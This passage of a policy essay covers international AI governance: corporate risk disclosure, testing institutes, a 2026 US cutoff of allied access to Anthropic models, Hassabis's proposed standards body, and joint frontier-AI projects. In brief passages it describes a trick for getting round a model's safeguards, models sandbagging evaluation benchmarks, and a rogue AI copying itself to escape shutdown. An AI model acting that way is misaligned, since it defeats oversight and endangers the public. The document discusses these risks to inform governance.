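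A broader study suggests that companies also prefer to discuss some risks over others. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They used a language model to find mentions of 24 kinds of AI risk, with people checking the results, and compared the findings with 272 experts' judgments of which risks were most severe.

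Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among companies developing general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The experts ranked racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety among the most severe risks, but hardly any company in the sample mentioned it.

The study has clear limits as evidence about the Hiroshima Process. It covers public documents in general, and it includes only listed companies, which leaves out several leading developers that were privately owned when the sample was drawn up. A company can also manage a risk without writing about it. Still, Saeri and colleagues identify an easily fixed flaw in the OECD's questionnaire, which even in its new version has no question about which risks a company faces. They recommend asking companies about a standard set of risks, plus others suited to each company's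 role, and about the measures that address each risk. A frontier developer would then have to write something about misalignment or visibly leave the answer blank.

### The network of testing institutes

Governments have also learned to test AI models themselves. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and an international network of such bodies first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. Members must have the technical ability to test AI or intend to develop that ability, but they do not have to be democracies. Singapore, which V-Dem does not class as a democracy, has one of the most active institutes.

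The British and American institutes and the network have all dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security and less on problems such as bias. The American one changed its name that June, and in December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the network's technical work fairly well, and probably also helped keep the United States involved after Vance and Kratsios had dismissed much of the concern about AI safety.

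The network's first three joint tests were mostly about whether different countries could measure the same thing in the same way. In 2024 several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its ability to work in different languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a document it was given. A second exercise tested whether safeguards in models from Mistral and Google, such as those against helping with crimes, worked in ten languages. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. In 2025 a third exercise tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

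A treaty that limits AI capabilities would lead to repeated disputes if governments measured those capabilities differently. For example, if Britain found that a model succeeded at 60% of hacking tasks and Japan found 40%, because Britain had given it more attempts, they would disagree about whether it had crossed a limit of 50%.

But governments learned little from the joint exercises about the most dangerous systems. The first two used open-weight models that were already public, and none of the three tested whether a model could automate AI research or evade human control. Pairs of institutes have done the most useful testing. In late 2024 the British and American institutes together tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests covered areas including biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the institutes depended on the companies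 for access to the models.

### Legal force, coverage and speed

| Arrangement | Legal force | Coverage of frontier AI | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Binding on states that ratify it, once it takes effect | Mostly excludes research before release; governments choose how to treat companies | Over five years from outline to earliest possible start |
| Hiroshima code and reports | Voluntary, with no checks on accuracy | Covers several dangerous abilities; some leading developers report | Five months to agree the code; nearly two years to the first reports |
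| Network of institutes | None; testers rely on companies' cooperation | Joint tests of public models; some members also test frontier models before release | Six months from a political agreement in Seoul to the first joint test |

Of the three, only the treaty can bind anyone, but it exempts much of what a frontier laboratory does. The voluntary arrangements deal more directly with the laboratories and started much sooner. A government that wants to act before AI surpasses human researchers, which the AI Futures Project expects in 2027, would therefore get more from improving the testing and reporting than from drafting another general treaty.

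Binding rules do not have to be slow, however. The EU's AI Act applies directly in 27 countries because their governments had already given the EU power to make laws. Most of the treaty's delay came from asking dozens of parliaments and ministries to start from scratch.

### Whether modest agreements lead to stronger ones

The best argument for these arrangements is that governments can add to them later. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, countries agreed to study the ozone layer and cooperate to protect it, but accepted no limits on the chemicals that damaged it. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, many of them agreed to cut those chemicals. The AI treaty is also a framework that governments may supplement with "further instruments", and its drafters expected countries' approaches to private companies to develop over time.

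The ozone case had other advantages. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica two months after countries adopted the Vienna Convention, and the United States, a major producer of the chemicals, pushed for strong limits. The convention was already in place, which helped governments use this opportunity. Wilkinson and colleagues found the same about existing frameworks in crises generally. There have been frightening incidents with AI too, but the United States now opposes binding international limits.

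Even voluntary reporting can change how companies work. Organizations that took part in the Hiroshima framework said it helped them build skills and coordinate internally, according to *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* adds that disclosures can build a body of evidence for policymakers.

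Something similar happened with climate reporting, as Saeri and colleagues describe. An international task force recommended a common format in 2017, and mandatory standards later absorbed it. Britain's listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe, but this was after the law required them to report those emissions. The international standards came out in 2023, six years after the recommendations. If AI reporting took as long, counting from the OECD's launch of the reporting scheme in 2025, the equivalent standards would arrive in 2031.

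Modest agreements could also make governments complacent, though there is little sign of this so far. Many of the European leaders who called for binding safety measures in September 2026 did so even though they already had both the AI Act and the Hiroshima code.

The argument about building expertise is strongest for the testing institutes, whose staff learn by examining real models and would be hard to replace quickly in a crisis. It is weaker for the OECD's scheme, whose new participants are mainly companies that pose little danger. More reports from small businesses may help their customers, but governments will not learn from these reports how to supervise a laboratory that is automating its own research.

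The treaty has produced the least expertise, because its conference cannot meet until the treaty enters into force. Even if that happens in February 2027, the first national reports will not be due until 2029.

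## The Evian summit and access to American models

The treaty, the company reports and the testing network all concern how to manage AI models, but none gives one democracy the right to use another's models. This gap became a problem in June 2026, when the United States cut its allies off from two of the world's strongest models three days before the G7 summit in Evian, France.

### The order of June 12

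Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable was for the general public and had the stronger safeguards. Before the order, selected organizations in more than 15 countries, including some that run health care, power and water systems, could use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own software, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

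At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the threat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The trick was mainly to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and saw a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any trick. It argued that no developer can block every such trick, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

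Anthropic had obvious reasons to play the problem down. But even if the danger was serious, an order based on nationality was a strange response, since an American criminal could use the trick just as easily as a Canadian one.

According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, the order was also the first time the Commerce Department had applied export controls to access to an AI model. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had not treated the use of software over the internet as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The department partly relied on a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, yet it required a license for all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

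### What the leaders agreed

At the summit's opening dinner on June 15, allied officials talked to Lutnick about letting "trusted partners" outside the United States use the restricted models. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. Giving countries that status would let them decide which of their banks and hospitals needed a model, instead of leaving each trusted company directly dependent on Washington.

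Two days later the leaders had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies. According to Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, this was only the second time G7 leaders had met business executives in a formal summit session. The guests included a chief executive from every G7 country and one from India. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reads the guest list as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that the meeting did not deal with the order and settled nothing.

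The leaders' written agreement on frontier AI is one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked their finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's opportunities and risks further, including its effects on banks, productivity and jobs. They also asked the G7's group of cybersecurity experts to share more information about frontier models "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another more. The paragraph does not mention access to models or testing them before release. Five days after the order to Anthropic, the United States joined the other G7 members in calling on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", in a passage of the statement about energy and other commodities.

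Bitter credits the leaders with a stronger commitment, an agreement to "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. The quoted phrase comes from a separate declaration on children's safety online. In it, the G7 leaders said that research benefits from shared data and impartial evaluations that measure the "impact on minors' safety", and they promised to support such research. This could help a regulator study how chatbots affect children, but it doesn't address whether a model can attack a power grid.

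Kirton calculates that G7 members complied with 91% of the commitments on AI, quantum computing and digital policy they made at their 2025 summit. Members will probably comply with the Evian paragraph too, because a promise to hold more discussions is easy to keep.

### What became of the trusted partners

On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, exempting "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the partners were all American. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group whose names it had shared with officials.

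The Commerce Department lifted the order on both models on June 30, eighteen days after issuing it. Fable was publicly available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic resumed plans to give Mythos to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, but the department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The European Commission had won an offer of Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. At the start of July it was back in talks with Anthropic and using a cybersecurity model from OpenAI in the meantime.

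Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the Trump administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models early (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official said the White House did not approve private companies' releases.

In September the restrictions reached Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and limited the model to American organizations. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports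 that the administration dropped the request in October.

Between June and October, foreign access depended on a series of American decisions about particular models and users. Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners, and its institute is the best-funded government body of its kind. If Britain could lose early access for part of the autumn, countries such as Greece and South Korea can hardly rely on having it.

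The American argument for going first has some merit. An official told Politico that the government wanted to be sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A model that finds flaws in software is most valuable to whoever has it first, and any leak could help an attacker. But British and American banks are connected and use much of the same software. According to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, made this point at Evian when she said that Europe and the United States had a common interest in people and companies being able to use the best models safely. A short head start for American defenders is compatible with that interest if everyone knows when it will end.

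### Pax Silica and the search for independence

Europeans still had no access to either model when a senior Commission official traveled to the United States on June 23 to sign the Pax Silica declaration for the EU, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that Germany, Greece and the Netherlands also joined. The United States had launched the pact in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI chips and the minerals needed to make them. France had called it colonization, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*.

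Signing committed the EU to little. Paulic's *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* says the declaration is "not legally binding" and leaves the EU free to regulate as it likes. But the Europeans may have missed a chance to bargain. The United States cannot get the most advanced chips without Dutch machines, and a promise of notice before any future cutoff would have been a modest request in return.

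Pax Silica admits non-democracies. Its members include Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Countries qualify by having something the supply chain needs, such as minerals, factories or money. In this respect it is a rival to Amodei's coalition, which would start from shared political values. At the June meeting, 35 countries signed a separate declaration that commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

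Shortly before signing the Pax Silica declaration, the European Commission adopted a "Technological Sovereignty Package", which included a proposed law to make the EU's chip supply more resilient, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for what they called the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had decided to work with the United States where they could and "build around what we can't".

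Independence can help a country cooperate with the United States on better terms, because a country with a tolerable alternative to American models can refuse the worst of Washington's conditions. European governments could build that alternative jointly, but Chinese open-weight models are already available and much cheaper. Anyone can download one, and neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy running in Singapore. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

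American officials restricted access to American models partly to keep dangerous abilities from China, but each cutoff gives other countries a reason to adopt Chinese models. This should worry those officials more than European sovereignty does.

### Hassabis's standards body

At the Evian lunch, Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" into incompatible rules. Hassabis called for a US-led standards body that would work closely with "the international democratic community", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Hassabis published the details on July 14 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

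The body would work as follows:

1. It would choose a set of benchmarks and update them often. Any model that scored above a threshold would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. Models below the threshold, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.
2. Developers would voluntarily hand over frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. US government laboratories would help where national security was at stake.
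3. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.
4. Developers and the body would keep working together on serious flaws that came to light after release.

Industry would provide most of the money so the body could afford top researchers and enough compute. Hassabis wants independent experts to hold a majority on the board, as he told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so companies could not train their models to pass them. He hopes other countries would later build on this American start to create shared international standards, but he doesn't explain how they would get a say.

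Defining frontier models by what they can do is better than defining them by training compute, but a developer could cheat by training a model to do badly on the benchmarks used to decide whether it needs a review. Secret tests would also help with this.

The 30-day period is politically shrewd because President Trump's executive order of June 2 had already asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Chatham House says officials reportedly cut this from 90 days after lobbying. A month is probably enough to run a standard set of tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result.

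The larger limitation is that the review begins only when a company is ready to sell a model, so models that a company uses internally could escape it, as they could escape the Council of Europe treaty. Recursive self-improvement could therefore get well under way without the body testing the systems involved. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the review also would not cover a model that a government built for its own army. Hassabis says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough, but it would need to know what they were doing long before release.

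### Whether FINRA is a good model

FINRA can fine stockbrokers or ban them from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. FINRA's power comes from a law that requires nearly every firm selling securities to the American public to belong to it. In its voluntary stage, Hassabis's body would be funded by industry, as FINRA is, but would lack this power.

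FINRA's critics say it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn quotes a former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay them than follow the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it applied the label to no firms, although one consultancy found at least 13 that deserved it. An AI body would face stronger pressure to be lenient because it would depend on a handful of companies for its money, its access to models and much of its expertise, whereas FINRA oversees thousands of firms and can lose any one of them without much trouble.

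There is still a good case for an industry-funded body. Governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and the US government's own testing center lost its director in July after about three months in the job. The proposal also appealed to people who rarely agree about regulation, including Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical argument for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones, along with independent audits.

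Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026. The administration drafted an executive order to create a similar body, but the plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The private standards authority that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027 could carry out the voluntary stage, but it could not bar anyone from the American market without a government's help.

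### How rules on money laundering and banks get enforced

Brookings argues that the G7 should accept the companies' offer, but that governments and civil society should help write the standards and compliance should be compulsory. It also wants the standards to cover how AI companies treat competitors and customers, for example by requiring them to give application developers fair access to models and compute.

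Hassabis's independent board members only partly achieve the first change, since experts in machine learning do not represent patients, workers or the customers of a hacked bank. But adding competition policy could easily delay the safety tests, because companies and governments disagree about it far more than about biological weapons. A separate body could handle competition policy instead.

Brookings cites two precedents for enforcement, the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Both have changed how countries behave, although neither can impose fines.

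The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it took on terrorist financing in 2001. Experts from other governments visit a country, check whether its police, courts and banks really apply the rules, and publish their findings. A country with serious gaps gets a list of things to fix and goes on a public "grey list" until it has fixed them. The worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a blacklist, and the task force asks governments to make their banks take special precautions with these countries or restrict business with them. Even grey-listing hurts, because foreign banks examine the country's payments more closely and may turn away its customers. The United Arab Emirates went on the grey list in March 2022, tightened its controls, pursued more money-laundering cases, and came off the list in February 2024.

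Central bank governors from a slightly larger group of rich countries than the G7 set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after a German bank, Herstatt, collapsed and left foreign banks unpaid. Brookings wrongly says that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis. Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital and cash banks must hold, followed that crisis. These rules bind a bank only after its own country has adopted them. National regulators then enforce them, and can limit a bank's dividends or ultimately close it. The committee publishes reviews of whether each member's rules match what it agreed to.

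Market access has also helped to spread the Basel rules. In January 1987, American and British regulators agreed on a common minimum for bank capital. Foreign banks might have to meet it to do business in New York and London, and Japan, whose banks held relatively little capital, soon joined the negotiations. The Basel Committee adopted its first capital accord in July 1988. This is probably the best historical case for Hassabis's approach, because two democracies that controlled the most important markets set a standard and others accepted it within eighteen months.

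The Financial Action Task Force was even faster, publishing its first forty recommendations within a year of its creation. An AI body that started in December 2026 and kept to these two timetables would have its first standards between late 2027 and mid-2028. That may be too late for the first AI systems that outperform the best human researchers, but a treaty would take much longer.

The Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee both began with rich democracies and later admitted China, in 2007 and 2009 respectively. Their founders mattered because they had important banks, rather than because they held elections. The same pattern would suit AI, with the countries that have frontier developers and chip factories starting first and China joining once the standards exist. China seems less likely to join while the chip controls remain, since the Basel Committee imposed no comparable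 restriction on its new members.

Enforcement would also be harder for AI than for dollar payments, which have few good substitutes, because a country shut out of American AI can use a Chinese model. It would still need chips to run the model at scale, so control over chips and data centers may be a better means of pressure than control over models. Hassabis warned Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have the hacking abilities of today's best models, as well as more dangerous biological and nuclear abilities.

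Countries with the largest markets can also fail to apply standards they helped to write, and smaller countries can do little about it. The Basel Committee finished the last part of Basel III in 2017 and expected countries to apply it from 2022, but by the end of 2025 neither the United States nor Britain had done so.

### Why other states would accept American approval

Kahn compares Hassabis's plan with drug regulation. Regulators in many countries rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration because it has more staff and data. Most frontier developers are American, and testing models for dangerous nuclear or biological knowledge requires secrets that few governments have. For a country like Portugal, relying on competent American tests would be better than running poor ones of its own.

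Such reliance can end quickly, as it did in aviation. Other countries had long trusted the US Federal Aviation Administration to certify Boeing's aircraft. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did. European regulators then did their own review and let it fly again about two months after the Americans did. They had learned that a regulator can be too close to a company that its country wants to succeed. The three leading AI laboratories matter at least as much to Washington as Boeing does.

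A second safety review is useful even when the first is unbiased. Suppose that 10 out of 100 new models have a dangerous flaw, and an American review catches 8 of them. If a British institute repeats the same tests, it will probably miss the same two. If it uses different tests that are equally good and fail for unrelated reasons, it will catch 80% of the flawed models the Americans missed, and on average only 0.4 will get through. Allies would therefore contribute more by testing independently than by accepting an American certificate, and Americans would be safer too. The White House was giving up some of this protection when it asked companies to keep new models from the British institute.

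The June order adds a political reason for doubt. An American body could judge a model safe for Americans, and the US government could still deny it to everyone else. The body could also approve a model whose dangers fall mainly on other countries. Omran Sharaf, a senior Emirati official, told Axios that partners should be part of the process, so that they apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

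The United States could make its approval more attractive by giving allied institutes seats on the body, sharing full test results with them, and publishing the grounds on which it might cut off access to a model. It could also promise advance notice, except in an emergency. Allies would value these promises because they would limit what the United States could do. The promises would be most convincing if written into law, since a president can withdraw a promise as quickly as issue an order.

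The EU can start cooperating before any of this happens. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can already demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. The office could accept American test results as evidence, run its own tests where it had doubts, and still make the final decision.

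## Proposals for democracies to build advanced AI together

Several researchers think democracies should build advanced AI together as well as regulate it. A country that part-owned a frontier model would not have to ask Washington for access to it, as American allies did in June 2026. The researchers disagree about how many laboratories there should be and whether to include the United States.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

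Yoshua Bengio's plan assumes that regulation will sometimes fail. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), he warns that some countries will have weak rules, criminals will ignore the rules, and companies or armies may cut corners to beat a competitor. Someone could then lose control of a powerful AI system or deliberately give it a harmful goal. Such a "rogue AI" might help make a biological weapon, coordinate millions of computer viruses, or copy itself across computers so that nobody could shut it down. Bengio thinks people would need AI at least as capable as the rogue AI to defend themselves.

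He proposes that laboratories in several democracies develop this defensive AI. They would be independent nonprofits with mostly public funding, and their rules would forbid them from using AI to gain military or economic dominance. An umbrella organization would set safety standards and could pool computing power. The laboratories would share their advances with one another but hide much of their work from everyone else, since a rogue AI could read any defense they published.

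Bengio wants several laboratories mainly so that they can check one another. If a dictator took over the only democracy with such AI, nobody could resist. If one laboratory accidentally built a rogue AI, the others could fight it with systems about as capable. He prefers democracies because dictators tend to settle on one interpretation of events and act on it with too much confidence, while democratic debate keeps several under consideration. That is probably true on average, though American and British leaders were confidently wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

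The sharing that keeps the laboratories equal could also make them fail together. Suppose each of four laboratories has a 10% chance of building a rogue AI. If their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. If they all use the same training method and it has a hidden flaw, the chance that all four fail could be close to 10%. The laboratories would be safer if some of them used different methods, even if that slowed their progress.

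A defender may also need more than equal ability, because it has to protect every hospital and power station while an attacker only needs to get into one. Bengio admits that nobody knows how to build AI that is guaranteed to be safe, and this applies to defensive AI too.

### A frontier model for the middle powers

Two years later, Bengio and 28 others published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that middle powers build frontier models together, and says members would gain higher productivity and stronger armed forces. These aims are broader than those of Bengio's earlier idea, which was for laboratories devoted only to defending humanity.

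They argue that middle powers otherwise have to choose between dependency and weakness. If these countries buy American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data, raise its prices or cut them off. If they do without, their companies and armies fall behind. A single country's own AI company would struggle to reach the frontier.

Countries could also use open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once a country has a copy. Abecassis and colleagues argue, however, that governments will probably stop developers from releasing the most dangerous models, so the gap between open and closed models will grow. This may well happen, but the gap is still only about three months.

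The partnership would have a few core research sites, because good researchers need to work near one another, but it could also use data centers elsewhere. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and receive rights to use the models. Appointed managers would run the project without needing every government's consent for each decision. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article that restates the case, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Members would share the cost of training, and each would run its own copies of the model.

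Abecassis and colleagues project the following costs by extending past trends:

| Year | Largest training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

A $20.6 billion cluster would cost less than half a percent of Germany's yearly economic output, and twice that, to allow for experiments and failed runs, would still be under 1%. This undermines part of the argument, the claim by Abecassis and colleagues that no middle power could sustain a frontier program alone without something like a wartime economy.

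The claim makes sense only if the real costs are much higher, and they may be. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their estimation method has significant limitations. They also note that Amodei expected a single training run to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, four to nine times their own figure, and that another forecaster expects clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

Spending by the leading companies also points to higher costs. American companies were forecast to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. In February 2026, Amazon announced plans for about $200 billion of capital spending that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, for $175–185 billion. The EU has committed a little over €20 billion to AI computing, equal to about six weeks of Amazon's planned spending. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Amazon's total includes warehouses and computers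 that serve customers, whereas the partnership would mainly pay for training. Still, Abecassis and colleagues accept that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment.

The partnership would also start with few chips. In October 2025, the clusters counted in the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. Europe's plans for five "Gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027 would narrow the gap considerably. But the chips would come from American companies, so the US government could stop a project meant to end dependence on the United States by blocking their export.

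The estimate of talent needs similar care. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That count includes anyone who moved from Iran to California decades ago, and citation totals reflect old papers more than recent engineering. Abecassis and colleagues hope good salaries and a public mission would "call home" many of these people. Some would probably come, but many would have to give up valuable shares in their companies.

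So far, governments have preferred smaller projects. Canada and Germany have an AI alliance, which Canada's AI minister showcased at a conference in September (Hogg 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes Canada's strategy as building its own capacity and joining coalitions on particular issues.

Chatham House suggests that middle powers work with companies such as Google DeepMind or DeepSeek on smaller, cheaper models, including ones trained to imitate a larger model. These would be good enough for many hospitals and tax offices. But someone else would have to build the larger model and let others imitate it.

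### An American-led project with shared control

The most detailed design is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. It includes a draft treaty, though its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, which is much more demanding than Legg's definition of minimal AGI.

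The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. All nine are democracies, but Forethought chose them for their intelligence ties or their role in the chip industry. France and Taiwan could join only later, as ordinary members. Forethought left Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

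Members would stop using more than 10^27 computing operations to train a model unless the project approved. Other countries that also followed this limit would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use the technology to violate their sovereignty. The project would shut everyone else out of trade in AI.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could win any ordinary vote alone. The other eight founders would share 15%. The project would reserve 10% of the equity for cooperating countries and sell the remaining 23% in stages. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of five of its eight partners, and any four founders could block a major decision.

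The founders' consent matters because the United States could end up with more than two-thirds of the votes. Companies could buy equity but would not get votes. If they bought all 23% and the rules counted only equity that carries votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. The draft treaty omits the requirement for the founders' consent, so the allies should insist on adding it.

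The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and half its computing power would be in the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have a kill switch for the data centers, to stop the Americans from taking over. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and split the key among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them.

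One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest case, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing, because infinitely many lines pass through it, but two people can combine their points and draw the line. To require six people, the method uses a curve that nobody can work out from fewer than six points.

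The United States might well refuse to let other governments shut down its data centers. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the design, suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. This would be a weaker check, since a US government that broke the agreement would still have its own chips.

The table summarizes how Forethought compares its project with the main alternatives.

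| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Harder for one country to abuse; more legitimate; possibly a larger lead | More bureaucracy; more people who could leak secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | Less racing; probably better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
| A project led by the UN | Easier to agree; fewer concessions to authoritarian states | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

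Forethought tentatively prefers the international project. But its author has become more hesitant, partly because AI that improves its own software may speed up progress less than once seemed likely, and partly because companies may make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

### How Intelsat shared control of satellites

Forethought models its project on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961, and in August 1962 Congress set up an American company, COMSAT, to pursue it. Two years later the United States signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969.

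According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each country's votes in Intelsat depended on how much it would use the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other countries, so some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

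The United States could have built a satellite communications system alone. It shared control because it needed other countries to host ground stations and wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, which would have been harder if Washington had imposed a system on them. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which had little reason to serve poor countries. Members did not have to be democracies, and Spain joined while Franco was its dictator.

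Intelsat's founders agreed quickly in part because they postponed the hardest questions. In 1964 the United States got favorable terms and promised to renegotiate them later. The Europeans could accept a poor deal because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40%.

Forethought's draft treaty also calls for permanent arrangements no more than five years after AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But an American lead in AGI might grow, since AGI could help the United States build better AI. The allies would then have less bargaining power in the second negotiation than in the first. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away future influence if it expects its dominance to increase. The allies should therefore plan for the possibility that the interim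 terms will last.

### A partnership like the F-35

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies, modeled on the F-35 fighter jet program. Allies helped pay for the jet and supplied parts, and their contributions affected how much technology they received and when. Belfield mentions that the program is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

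The partners would first order the next generation of chips in advance and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot worked, they would build a larger cluster every year or two. Eventually chipmakers would sell their best chips first to the partnership, and perhaps only to it, so most private developers would join or build smaller models. Member countries could use the partnership's models through a central service or receive copies under license.

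Belfield ranks this plan against private projects and a purely national one on seven criteria. The allied plan comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, meant to contribute to the debate rather than settle it.

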